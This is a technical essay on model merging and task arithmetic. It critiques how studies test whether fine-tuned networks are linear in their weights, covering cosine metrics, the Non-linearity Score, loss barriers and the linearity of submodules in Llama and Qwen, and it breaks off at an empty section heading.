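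Suppose a layer has two features. The pre-trained model gives (100, 0), linearity predicts (102, 0) for the merged model, and the merged model actually gives (100, 2). The raw cosine between the predicted and actual features is 0.9998. After subtracting (100, 0), the predicted change is (2, 0) and the actual change is (0, 2), so the delta cosine is 0. Linearity predicted a change in the wrong feature, but the raw cosine was still close to 1 because most of both vectors came from the pre-trained model.

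When the shared part is long, 1 − cosine is roughly ½ × (sideways error / feature length)², which here is ½ × (2/100)² = 0.0002. If the features were ten times longer and the changes stayed the same, 1 − cosine would be a hundred times smaller.

The baseline corrects for some of this, since it contains the same shared part, but a bad merge can still beat it. Suppose there are three features, and the pre-trained model gives (100, 0, 0), model A gives (100, 2, 0) and model B gives (100, 0, 2). For the averaged weights, linearity predicts (100, 1, 1). The baseline value of 1 − cosine, between A and B, is 0.0004. Here are four possible results for the averaged model:

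| Features of the averaged model | 1 − raw cosine | Raw coefficient | Delta cosine | Delta coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1, 1), as linearity predicts | 0 | 1.0000 | 1 | 1 |
| (100, 0.5, 0.5), half the predicted change | 0.000025 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (100, 2, 0), a copy of model A | 0.0001 | 1.0000 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (100, 0, 0), no change from θ0 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | undefined | 0 |

In every row, 1 − cosine is at most a quarter of the baseline, even in the last row, where averaging has removed the effect of both fine-tunes. The quarter arises because a copy of model A is half as far from the average as A is from B, and for small angles 1 − cosine is roughly proportional to the square of the angle. So a raw cosine result provides little evidence unless 1 − cosine is far below a quarter of the baseline. Even then, it can miss a large error in the size of the change, as the second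 row shows. The raw coefficients don't distinguish the rows, because all four round to 1.000.

Activation functions can inflate raw cosines too. Both papers by Zhou and colleagues use features recorded after the activation function, and if that function is ReLU, the features can't be negative. Two long, unrelated vectors of random Gaussian numbers have a cosine near 0, but applying ReLU to both raises it to about 0.32.

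The problem is more serious when the shared part is larger, and its size varies between layers and models. An easy check is to report the length of Δf as a fraction of the length of f. The raw and delta tests will probably agree fairly well if fine-tuning changes the features by half their length, but the raw test is close to useless if the change is only 1%.

Delta tests can also err in the other direction, making a linear network look nonlinear, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnifies rounding errors. In bfloat16, a number format many language models use, the representable numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. Rounding alone could easily throw off a change of 2 in a feature of size 100 by a tenth or more. Running these tests at higher precision is therefore safer.

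### How the two numbers combine

The cosine and the coefficient together determine the size of the prediction's error. Write s for the cosine between the actual change a and the predicted change p, and c for the projection coefficient, and split a into a part along p and a part at right angles to it. The part along p has length c‖p‖. The whole of a has length c‖p‖/s, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the sideways part is c²‖p‖²(1/s² − 1). The error a − p has the same sideways part, and its part along p has length |1 − c|·‖p‖. Adding the squares and dividing by ‖p‖² gives

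‖a − p‖² / ‖p‖² = (1 − c)² + c²(1/s² − 1)

The first term comes from getting the length along p wrong, and the second from movement in directions that linearity did not predict. When the coefficient is a perfect 1, only the second term remains, and it can be surprisingly large:

| Delta cosine (with coefficient 1) | Error as a share of the predicted change |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
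| 0.95 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 48% |
| 0.7 | 102% |
| 0.5 | 173% |

Even a cosine of 0.9 leaves an error about half the size of the predicted change, and a different projection coefficient doesn't reduce it much. For a given cosine s, the error is smallest when the coefficient c equals s². The error is then √(1 − s²) times the size of the predicted change, which is still 44% for a cosine of 0.9.

Neither the cosine nor the projection coefficient is enough alone. If the predicted change is (1, 0) and the actual change is (1, 5), the coefficient is 1, even though the cosine is 0.20 and the error is five times the size of the predicted change. If the actual change is instead (3, 0), the cosine is 1, even though the actual change is three times as long as predicted.

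Of these two failures, the sideways one is probably the bigger worry in a real network, because there are so many sideways directions. Each layer of Llama-2-7B, one of the language models that Dai and colleagues tested, outputs 4,096 features per token. Suppose the actual change equals the predicted change plus a random vector of the same length. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction, so the coefficient would be within a few hundredths of 1 on nearly every input, and averaging over inputs would bring it even closer. The projection distance would be almost 0, and only the cosine, at about 0.71, would reveal the error. Dai and colleagues report the projection distance in the main text and the cosine in an appendix.

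Reporting the relative error ‖a − p‖/‖p‖ directly is simpler, since anyone who can compute the cosine already has both vectors. It also works when the vectors are at right angles, where s = 0 and the formula breaks down. In their 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues used a similar measure, the normalised distance ‖u − v‖²/(‖u‖‖v‖), to check two conditions that together imply LLFC. This distance increases with errors in either direction or length, but they tested LLFC itself with the cosine.

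Dividing the error by the length of the actual change, instead of the predicted change, gives a natural baseline, because predicting no change then has an error of exactly 1. In the example with features (100, 2), the error has length √8 and the actual change has length 2, so the ratio is 1.41. The linear prediction is therefore worse than predicting no change, even though its raw cosine is 0.9998.

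### What averages hide

The projection distance is the distance between the average coefficient and 1, so coefficients above and below 1 can cancel out. If half the inputs have a coefficient of 0.5 and the other half have 1.5, the projection distance is 0, although every prediction is off by half. Averaging each input's distance from 1 would instead give 0.5. The two clusters would be obvious in distribution plots like those in the 2024 paper.

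A few unusual inputs can also make the average look bad when the coefficient is close to 1 on almost all inputs. The coefficient has the squared length of the predicted change in its denominator, so it can be very large on inputs that fine-tuning barely affects. If 99 inputs have a coefficient of 1 and one has a coefficient of 100, the average is 1.99. Dividing the sum of a·p over all inputs by the sum of ‖p‖² avoids this, because inputs with tiny predicted changes then count for very little.

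Dai and colleagues also averaged their results over merging coefficients. For two models, they used all 25 combinations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For three models, they used the 27 combinations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the error is mostly quadratic, merging at 0.2 produces a fifth of the relative error of merging at 1, so the average can look good even when merging at 1 fails. The grid for three models also stops at 0.7, which might partly explain why merging three models' submodules appeared more linear than merging two.

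The baseline for the delta cosine is meant to be the average cosine between the feature deltas of each pair of fine-tuned models, but the printed formula gives half that average. It adds up the cosines over pairs with t < t′, which counts each pair once, and then divides by T(T − 1), although T models form only T(T − 1)/2 such pairs. Two models with identical feature deltas would therefore get a baseline cosine of 0.5 instead of 1.

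This error makes the merged model look better by comparison. If the true average is 0.4, the baseline for 1 − cosine should be 0.6, but the formula gives 0.8. The error may be only in the printed formula, not in the code that produced the results, but anyone reusing the formula should divide by T(T − 1)/2.

Even the corrected baseline is easy to beat. When two models' feature deltas have equal lengths and are at right angles, the baseline value of 1 − cosine is 1, while a merged model that copied one of the two models would score 0.29. A score far below the baseline therefore shows that the merged model has something in common with the prediction, but not that the prediction is accurate.

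### The Non-linearity Score

For a single fine-tuned model, Dai and colleagues proposed a measure based only on distances. Let D(α, β) be the distance between the features at θ0 + ατ and those at θ0 + βτ. If path linearity holds exactly, D(α, β) is |α − β| times the full distance D(0, 1). The Non-linearity Score is the mean squared departure from this:

∫∫ [D(α, β)/D(0, 1) − |α − β|]² dα dβ, with α and β each going from 0 to 1

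In practice they evaluated the network at 11 equally spaced points on the path, including both ends, and used the ordinary Euclidean distance:

Σi Σj [D(i/10, j/10)/D(0, 1) − |i − j|/10]², with i and j each going from 0 to 10

The discrete version sums over 121 pairs without dividing by 121, so the two formulas share a name but differ in scale by a factor of roughly 100. The scores reported for whole language models, between 2.1 and 4.3, must be on the scale of the sum. If 4.3 were an average, the error for a typical pair of points would be about twice the distance between the pre-trained and fine-tuned features, and the listed distances are far smaller than that.

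A score of exactly 0 does imply path linearity at the points tested, because only evenly spaced points on a straight line have all the right distances. It is harder to know what a small positive score means. Suppose the features travel at constant speed around a semicircle, with the pre-trained features at one end and the fine-tuned features at the other. Nobody would call this approximately straight. If the ends are 1 apart, two points on the semicircle are sin(π|α − β|/2) apart, and working out the integral gives a score of only 0.021. Some other paths are useful for comparison:

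| Path of the features | Gap from the straight-line prediction at α = 0.5 | Score as an integral | Score as a 121-pair sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 50% of the total change | 0.021 | 2.56 |
| Shallower circular arc | 25% | 0.0017 | 0.21 |
| Straight line, covering α² of the distance by α | 25% | 0.011 | 1.89 |

The last two paths miss the halfway prediction by the same amount, but their scores differ by a factor of six or more because the score is far less sensitive to bending than to uneven speed. Pushing the correct halfway point sideways by 10% of the total change increases its distance from the start only from 0.5 to about 0.51, while pushing it forward by the same amount increases the distance to 0.6. The score squares these changes in distance, so the forward push counts about a hundred times as much.

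Dai and colleagues describe the scores of submodules as "near zero", which is meaningful only relative to a reference value. On the scale of the sum, whole models score about the same as a semicircle or worse. Average scores for single layers range from 0.14 to 0.44 depending on the model. For comparison, an arc that misses the halfway prediction by a quarter of the total change would score 0.21. Scores vary a lot between layers, so many layers may be much straighter than these averages suggest, but an average in this range is not strong evidence that a typical layer is nearly linear.

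Plotting the distance to only one end of the path is even less informative. Llama-2-7B has a higher Non-linearity Score than the smaller model Qwen-2-0.5B (2.76 compared with 2.11), but it looks more linear on this plot. Its distance to the fine-tuned features departs from the ideal line by at most 7.4% of the total, compared with up to 17% for Qwen-2-0.5B. The likely reason for the mismatch is that the distance to the endpoint only places the features somewhere on a sphere around it, and they could be far from the straight line on that sphere.

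### The cosine between task vectors

Papers on merging often report another cosine, between the task vectors: cos(τ1, τ2) = τ1·τ2/(‖τ1‖‖τ2‖). It compares two sets of weight changes without running the network, so it can't test whether the network is linear in its weights.

The two-weight network from the first section, f(a, b) = a + b + c·ab, shows why. Its task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0 whatever the constant c is. But when both are added, the output differs from the additive prediction by c, which can be any number. Conversely, in a network that is exactly linear in its weights, the effects of two task vectors add exactly even if their cosine is 1.

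A cosine of 0 also doesn't guarantee that the two tasks won't affect each other. When c = 0, each task vector raises the same output by 1, so their feature deltas are identical even though the task vectors are at right angles. Whether two weight changes affect the same outputs depends on the Jacobian as well as the angle between them. *Mastering Task Arithmetic* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an indicator of weight disentanglement, τJp, that combines the task vector with the Jacobian. The cosine between derivatives taken at two different anchors is also a separate quantity. It measures how much the slope changes, not whether a merged model's features match a prediction.

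### What to report

Someone running one of these tests needs few extra runs of the network to make the result interpretable. At a minimum, the write-up should include:

- the exact weights tested, with separate results for each merging coefficient, especially 1;
- the cosine and projection coefficient of the feature deltas, along with the relative error ‖a − p‖/‖p‖;
- the length of the feature deltas relative to the features themselves;
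- the spread across inputs as well as the average;
- the scores for a copy of one model and for the unchanged pre-trained model, plus a pair of networks that ought to fail;
- for the Non-linearity Score, whether it is a sum or an average, and what a semicircle would get.

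## Do averaged weights give averaged features?

For image models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, averaging the weights seems to give roughly the average of the features. Most of the evidence comes from the 2024 paper on cross-task linearity (CTL) by Zhou and colleagues, which used the lenient raw-feature tests from the previous section. In other experiments, the pattern clearly fails for some pairs of text classifiers, even though both models in each pair started from the same checkpoint and learned the same task.

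### Two small networks

Zhou and colleagues trained two kinds of network themselves. The first was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers, with two hidden layers of 100 units. They pre-trained it for one epoch on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and then fine-tuned four copies for one epoch each, on digits rotated by 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees respectively. The second was a ResNet-18 image classifier, which they pre-trained for ten epochs on five of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset. They then fine-tuned four copies for ten epochs each, one on each of four other groups of five classes.

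The four copies form six pairs. The cosine test on each pair used α values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and test images from both tasks. The paper's main text shows results for the last three layers or blocks, and its appendix covers the rest. In every case, 1 − cosine was close to 0 and well below the baseline. The projection coefficients clustered around 1, and the cosines varied little between images.

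These results are plots of 1 − cosine, with no averages in the text. Such plots make errors look smaller than they are, because 1 − cosine grows roughly with the square of the error. If the test value is a fraction r of the baseline, the sideways error is about 2√r times the distance from the average to either model. A bar 5% as high as the baseline means an error of about 45% of that distance, though the bar is easy to mistake for zero. A bar 1% as high means an error of 20%.

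### Larger pre-trained models

The other tests used larger models, most of them public checkpoints. ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14 are vision transformers from CLIP. T5 is an older Google language model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer.

| Test | Models | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging models trained on one task | ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 with different settings | groups drawn from ten ImageNet models and five CIFAR-10 models |
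| Adding two task vectors | ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, eight image tasks | 28 pairs for each model |
| Adding two task vectors | T5-base, six language tasks | 15 pairs |
| Subtracting a task vector | the same ViT and T5 models | one task vector at a time |

As in the small networks, 1 − cosine was close to 0 compared with the baseline, and the coefficients were close to 1. Zhou and colleagues plotted every block of ViT-B/32 and the later blocks of the other two models.

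For the averaging test, they joined the features of all the image patches into one long vector. In ViT-B/32 at its usual image size, this vector covers 49 patches and one extra position that collects information for the classifier, with 768 features each. After the last block, only the extra position affects the classifier's output. If its features were at right angles to the predicted ones while all the patches matched perfectly, the cosine would still be about 0.98, assuming all 50 positions have feature vectors of similar length.

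The T5 tests discard even more detail. For the encoder, Zhou and colleagues averaged the features over all input tokens, so errors that point in different directions for different tokens can cancel. For the decoder, they used only the features that produce the first token of the answer.

The step sizes in the addition test are also uncertain. The captions give λ = 0.4, the scaling factor Ilharco and colleagues used. According to the main text, this means that the merged model is θ0 + 0.4(τ1 + τ2) and that its features are compared with the average of those at θ0 + 0.8τ1 and θ0 + 0.8τ2. In the captions' notation, all of these coefficients are half as large, which would make the error a quarter as large if it is mostly quadratic. Neither version tests adding the task vectors at full strength.

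*SyMerge* (2024) repeated the cosine test on ViT-B/32, pairing a model fine-tuned on SUN397, a scene dataset, with models for seven other tasks. The similarity stayed high at every mixing proportion from 0.1 to 0.9. The replication is useful, but it also uses raw features, so it has the same weakness as the original.

There is much less evidence on recent language models. In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues include Llama-2-13B in a list of architectures but describe no experiment on it, and in their conclusion they leave large language models to future work. Dai and colleagues studied these models in 2025, using feature deltas instead of raw features.

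### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

If CTL holds at the last layer, averaging two models' weights has the same effect as running both models and averaging their logits, at half the cost. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, had already proved a version of this for a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned descendant. Suppose the tangent model is exact along the line between them. Then

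f(θ0 + ατ) = f(θ0) + αJτ = (1 − α)f(θ0) + αf(θ0 + τ)

The second step works because Jτ equals f(θ0 + τ) − f(θ0) when the tangent model is exact. The output of the mixed weights then equals the mix of the two outputs. This equality is path linearity, so it can hold approximately even where the tangent at θ0 makes poor predictions.

When only the last layer is fine-tuned, averaging the weights gives exactly the same logits as averaging the models' logits, because the logits are fixed features multiplied by the weights being trained. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, they observed a difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs.

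They were mainly interested in accuracy, which turns out to be a poor way to detect that difference. They fine-tuned ViT-H/14, a larger vision transformer, in both ways and measured its accuracy on ImageNet and on five variants of it, such as sketches and unusual photographs:

| Layers fine-tuned | Test images | Pre-trained (α = 0) | Halfway (α = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | ImageNet | 72.9% | 81.5% | 84.0% |
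| Last only | Five variants, average | 65.3% | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| All | ImageNet | 72.9% | 82.9% | 85.4% |
| All | Five variants, average | 65.3% | 72.1% | 69.8% |

When only the last layer is fine-tuned, the logits are exactly linear in the weights. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning still gives a model whose ImageNet accuracy is 3 points above the average of the two original models' accuracies. On the ImageNet variants, the averaged model is more accurate than either of them. The accuracy curves have the same shape when all the layers are fine-tuned, so the averaged model's high accuracy is compatible with linearity but isn't evidence for it.

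Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging more directly, using 20 ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Across all 1,140 possible groups of three, the accuracy of the averaged weights rose linearly with the accuracy of the averaged logits. But each model appears in 171 groups, and a weak model would lower both accuracies in all of them. That could produce a strong correlation even if the two methods gave quite different logits. The feature comparison on ten such models is better evidence, despite the problems with raw cosines.

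### Stitching features into the pre-trained model

Even if merged weights do give averaged features, those features may not be useful. A network could need task-specific features, and averaging might ruin them. Zhou and colleagues tested whether averaged features are useful by stitching, which means computing features one way up to some layer and feeding them into the remaining layers of another model.

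One experiment averaged the features of two models, θ0 + λτ1 and θ0 + λτ2, at the ninth of ViT-B/32's 12 blocks and passed the result to the remaining blocks of the pre-trained model. This stitched model did comparably well on both tasks. With features from only one of the two models, it could do only that model's task. The experiment covered many pairs of tasks, with λ from 0.05 to 1.

This helps explain why merging works, assuming that merged weights produce averaged features. The experiment doesn't test that assumption, because it never uses the merged weights.

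Their stitching test for subtraction does use the edited weights. At block 19 of ViT-L/14, they replaced the pre-trained features with one of two things:

- the pre-trained features minus the feature delta of θ0 + λτ, which is what linearity predicts for θ0 − λτ;
- the actual features of the model with weights θ0 − λτ.

Both versions lost accuracy on the task as λ grew. Subtracting the feature delta left accuracy on the pre-training task almost unchanged, and the actual features performed similarly on both tasks.

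This is more informative than the raw cosine for subtraction, because the small task-specific change has to have the right effect on the predictions. But it is still a test of accuracy, and a model can be bad at a task in many ways. The two sets of features could differ considerably and still cause the same mistakes.

### Is a network a linear map from weights to features?

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that pre-trained networks act roughly as linear maps from weights to features, which goes further than their experiments show. They mostly tested points between two models that are both fairly close to θ0. The results suggest that the features at those points are close to the average of the two models' features, but not that the network has the same slope throughout the region or that the effects of full-strength task vectors add together.

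To extend CTL from pairs of models to larger groups, they also conjecture that it is transitive, meaning that if it holds between models A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. They base this on the pairs they tested, where it was true, but transitivity doesn't hold for functions in general. The two-weight network from the first section is a counterexample because its output is exactly linear from the pre-trained weights to each fine-tuned model, but not between the two fine-tuned models.

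Transitivity matters because two of their theorems assume it. The first extends CTL to averages of many models. The second is meant to connect CTL to weight disentanglement, the property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues associate with successful task arithmetic. Under the second theorem, if CTL holds for every pair of models with coefficients up to some limit β, then the effects of k task vectors separate into a sum, with one term for each vector, as long as no coefficient exceeds β/(k + 1). With β = 1, the limit is 1/9 for eight tasks. Even for two tasks it is 1/3, which is below the 0.4 in their captions.

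The theorem also establishes only half of weight disentanglement. It separates the output into terms, but it doesn't show that each task vector leaves the outputs on other tasks unchanged. The effects of two task vectors could add exactly, and each could still worsen performance on the other's task.

### What makes averaging more accurate

Zhou and colleagues found that longer pre-training strengthens CTL, as does fine-tuning on data that resembles the pre-training data (second section). The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks matter much less.

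For the first finding, they varied the pre-training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 0 to 20 epochs while keeping fine-tuning at ten. With more pre-training, 1 − cosine fell and the coefficients gathered around 1. Then they kept pre-training at ten epochs and varied fine-tuning from 0 to 20. The value of 1 − cosine rose slightly above 0 after the first epoch of fine-tuning, and the coefficients showed no clear trend.

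Pre-training may help simply because a longer-trained network has less left to learn. Fine-tuning would then change its features less, so the two models would share more of them, which is enough to lower 1 − cosine. Similar pre-training data could help for the same reason. One could test this explanation by checking whether 1 − cosine falls faster than the baseline. Zhou and colleagues measured the baseline in these experiments too, but they based their conclusions only on 1 − cosine and the coefficient.

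The result for similar fine-tuning tasks is more surprising, because 1 − cosine stayed nearly constant even when the two datasets were identical. The theorem in the second section implies that the gap should shrink as the two models get closer. Most of the distance between these models may have come from randomness in training, such as the order of the images, rather than from the difference between the tasks.

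The curvature of the network should matter as well. *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a training method that favors weights in flatter regions of the loss. On ViT-B/32, models trained this way had lower CTL errors in every layer for several pairs of tasks. That fits the theorem, although flatness of the loss isn't quite the same as flatness of the features.

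### Loss barriers

Linear mode connectivity, the low-loss property from the first section, offers a stricter check on linearity, though it works in only one direction. Take two models with weights θ1 and θ2, and let L be the loss on some dataset. The barrier between them is the furthest that the loss rises above a straight line:

barrier = maximum over α of [L(αθ1 + (1 − α)θ2) − αL(θ1) − (1 − α)L(θ2)]

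Linear mode connectivity requires two models to have similar losses on the same data, but models fine-tuned on different tasks usually don't. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at features instead.

A large barrier proves that the logits are far from linear between the two models. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in the logits, so the loss of a mix of logits is never higher than the same mix of the losses. If mixed weights gave exactly mixed logits, there could be no barrier.

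Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found large barriers between models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on the same data. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, on the MNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the data order and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

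They measured the loss along the line between every pair of models and grouped the models by the largest barrier on any part of that line. The models formed two clusters, well connected within each cluster but separated by barriers between them. The smaller cluster, of 12 models, had almost the same accuracy on MNLI as the rest, 83.9% compared with 84.4%.

The clusters differed much more on sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely only on shared words. "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other, so such a model will get the pair wrong. The smaller cluster was right on 9.6% of these pairs and the larger one on 30.1%. The models had apparently learned different rules from the same data, and averaging the weights of two models with different rules gave a model worse than either.

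Results on other tasks were mixed. A hundred BERT models that judged whether two questions meant the same thing also formed clusters. Among 48 models that judged whether sentences were grammatical, one outlier accounted for all the substantial barriers. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but had more pre-training, showed no clear clusters on MNLI, but its barriers were about as large as BERT's. This counts somewhat against the idea that more pre-training reliably makes fine-tuning more linear.

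Juneja and colleagues checked whether the separated models differed only in the order of their internal units. They looked for a reordering that would align the units within each attention head and found that none was needed, so differences in order probably don't explain the barriers.

The new classification layer may explain part of the difference from the CLIP results. Let h1 and h2 be the features that two models pass to their final layers, and W1 and W2 the weights of those layers. Even if averaging the weights gives exactly the average of h1 and h2, the logits at the midpoint differ from the average logits by

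−¼(W1 − W2)(h1 − h2)

The BERT models for MNLI began with different random values of W, so this term need not be small. In the standard task-arithmetic experiments on CLIP, the final layer is frozen, so there is no such term. Juneja and colleagues found that training BERT's final layer before the rest of the network greatly reduced the barriers. But differences in the final layer can't fully explain the barriers, because every model had its own random final layer and most pairs within a cluster were still well connected.

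### Longer fine-tuning and higher learning rates

Longer fine-tuning and higher learning rates usually move the weights further, so they should make averaging less accurate. Barriers do seem to grow this way. Juneja and colleagues tracked their models during training on the question-matching task and found that those near the middle of a cluster became more firmly separated from the other cluster over time, while a few near the boundary drifted towards the larger one.

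Most recent work on training length measures the accuracy of merged models instead. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (*From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, 2025) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on eight tasks and T5-base on seven, for between 2 and 2,048 steps. On T5, the separate models' average accuracy rose from 78.2% at 256 steps to 81.9% at 2,048, while the accuracy of the model merged by task arithmetic fell from 73.7% to 70.1%. Ending each task's training when its validation accuracy stopped improving raised the merged accuracy to 75.0%.

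Plain averaging of fully fine-tuned models did not get worse with longer training, although it was less accurate overall. Averaging seven models gives each task vector a coefficient of only 1/7, which should keep the nonlinear terms small. Plain averaging is also the merging method closest to what CTL tests, so the result is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the length of fine-tuning matters little. With LoRA, however, plain averaging did get worse with longer training, and its accuracy on the image tasks fell from 65.4% at 128 steps to 60.3% at 2,048.

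Horoi and colleagues blame memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the image examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss, so later training mostly fitted unusual cases. The resulting weight changes conflicted more between tasks, and merging destroyed more of what the models had learned about hard examples than about easier ones. But leaving the hardest examples out of training made the merged models worse, so some of this learning is useful.

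All of this could happen even if the network were linear in its weights. If each task vector changes the outputs on other tasks, adding several will cause damage even when their effects add perfectly. Separating this interference from nonlinearity would require comparing the merged model's logits with the linear prediction at each stage of training.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, ran a similar experiment on the newer 0.8-, 2- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 language models. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. They continued training to five times the optimal length, which is the number of steps that gave the lowest validation loss. By then, the models merged by plain averaging had lost 14 to 23 points of average accuracy. On mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter merge fell from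 64.8% at a quarter of the optimal length to 20.3% at five times that length.

TIES, a merging method that drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts, instead worked best with models trained well past the optimum. In Horoi and colleagues' LoRA experiments on images, however, it lost over 16 points with longer training. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their higher LoRA rank could be one reason for the disagreement. Because the effect of longer training can reverse depending on the merging method and the setting, merged accuracy is a poor measure of linearity.

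Their plain averages may also contain an error unrelated to the network's curvature. They describe the merged result as a single LoRA adapter but don't say whether they averaged the products BA or averaged A and B separately. Only averaging the products gives the average of the models' weights.

Kozodoi and colleagues also measured barriers. These grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimal training length, which they take as a sign that the models remained in one connected region. But they define the barrier as the highest loss on the path between two models minus the average of the two models' losses. If one model has a loss of 1 on some data and the other has a loss of 2, this barrier is at least 0.5 even if the loss never rises above a straight line between those values. Models trained on different tasks will often have unequal losses, and overtraining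 could widen the difference, so the growth in barriers doesn't establish that the models became less linear.

The effect of the learning rate is harder to isolate. Wortsman and colleagues found that higher rates could greatly reduce a fine-tuned model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, but this concerns the fine-tuned model, not the path to it. Horoi and colleagues saw more damage from long training with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but their learning rates for LoRA were also five to ten times higher. LoRA normally needs higher rates, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the experiment still can't separate the effect of the method from that of the rate. Kozodoi and colleagues kept the rate constant so that the models would keep changing after reaching their best validation loss, and they warn that this may have exaggerated the effects of overtraining.

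## Why do parts of a language model look more linear than the whole?

A language model looks far more linear when its parts are tested one at a time than when it is tested whole. Dai and colleagues found this by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on school mathematics problems, coding instructions and translation between Chinese and English, then comparing the whole models with their submodules. This is probably because a network multiplies the effects of its parts together, and testing a part alone leaves out most of that multiplication.

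Llama-2 is a stack of layers, 32 in the 7B model and 40 in the 13B model. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP, which processes each token separately. The attention block is divided into heads that work in parallel. Researchers can test any layer, attention block, MLP or head as a submodule.

### Scores for wholes and parts

The table gives the average Non-linearity Score for the two Llama models and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A score of 0 is ideal, and a semicircle would score 2.56.

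| Part tested | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen-2-0.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.11 | 4.26 |
| Layer | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Attention block | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.24 | 0.065 |
| MLP | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.081 |

The attention blocks in Llama-2 seem close to linear. A score of 0.023 corresponds to missing the halfway prediction by about 3% of the total change if the path is straight but uneven in speed, or by about 14% if it is a circular arc.

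The MLPs are harder to judge because their scores vary widely. On Llama-2-7B the standard deviation is 0.57, almost three times the average. If one MLP in nine scored 1.8 and the others scored 0, the average and standard deviation would roughly match these values. So most of the MLPs may be very linear while a few are nearly as curved as a whole model.

Of the four models, Qwen-2.5-7B has layers that are individually the most linear, but the model as a whole is the least linear. Much of its curvature comes from a short stretch of the path between α = 0.5 and α = 0.6, where the distance from its features to the fine-tuned features falls from 73% to 43% of the total. Dai and colleagues compare this to a threshold and suspect that it is related to the model's greater ability, but they did not test this.

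Submodules also looked more linear than whole models in the merging tests. When Dai and colleagues combined two or three task vectors, the submodules had smaller projection distances than the whole models and delta cosines closer to 1.

Merging three models also appeared more linear than merging two, but this may only be because the three-model tests used smaller coefficients. Repeating the two-model tests with the same coefficients (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) would show whether the number of models matters.

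### How linear parts make a curved whole

Dai and colleagues show that when one module feeds into another, the combined function can be nonlinear in the weights even if each module is linear in its own weights. Linearity in the inputs, by contrast, is preserved when functions are combined this way.

Suppose the first module's output is h0 before fine-tuning, and changing its weights by Δ1 changes this output in exact proportion, to h = h0 + C1Δ1. The second module is also linear in its own weights, so changing them by Δ2 gives

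output = f2(h; θ2) + C2(h)Δ2

where θ2 stands for the second module's pre-trained weights. For the pair to be linear, the output would have to be f2(h0; θ2) plus a fixed multiple of Δ1 and a fixed multiple of Δ2. There are two reasons it might not be. The function f2 can curve as its input moves from h0 to h. And the slope C2 depends on h, so the effect of changing the second module's weights depends on how far the first module's weights have moved.

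The dependence of C2 on h can make a network less linear than its parts even when it contains no curved functions. Suppose a chain of 32 multiplications, one for each layer of Llama-2-7B, starts with every factor at 1, and fine-tuning raises each factor to 1.1. If only one factor changes, the product goes from 1 to 1.1 and is 1.05 halfway, so it is exactly linear in that factor. If all the factors change together, the product reaches 1.1³², which is 21.1. Halfway there, every factor is 1.05 and the product is 4.8, whereas a straight line predicts 11.1.

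The curvature in (1 + 0.1)³² comes from the terms that involve changes to more than one factor. When the product is multiplied out, the 32 terms that involve a single change add up to 3.2. The 496 terms that involve two changes add up to 4.96, as do the 4,960 terms that involve three. Testing one factor at a time detects only 3.2 of the total change of 20.1.

The error depends on how much each factor changes as well as on how many factors there are. At the halfway point, the straight line is off by 31% of the total change when the factors end at 1.1, but by only 4% when they end at 1.01.

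This example greatly exaggerates what happens in a transformer. Skip connections add each block's output to its input, so a change in an early layer can also reach the end without every later layer multiplying it. In the chain, the entire effect comes from compounding growth in the length of the features. Normalisation prevents this compounding by rescaling the features before each block and again before the logits. But an early layer can still change the direction of the features, so later layers receive different inputs and their own weight changes have different effects.

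The four models do not become consistently less linear with depth, as one might expect if this were the only cause. Llama-2-13B has more layers than Llama-2-7B, but its lower score means it is more linear. Dai and colleagues describe the 7B model as the more linear of the two, which contradicts their own table. Four models are too few to settle the question, especially since fine-tuning may have moved their weights by different amounts.

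The evidence on width is mixed too. Dai and colleagues conclude that wider modules are slightly more linear, as neural tangent kernel theory suggests. The Qwen models fit this, but they come from different generations. Between the two Llama models, the MLPs are more linear in the wider one, but the attention blocks are slightly less linear.

### What the submodule tests leave out

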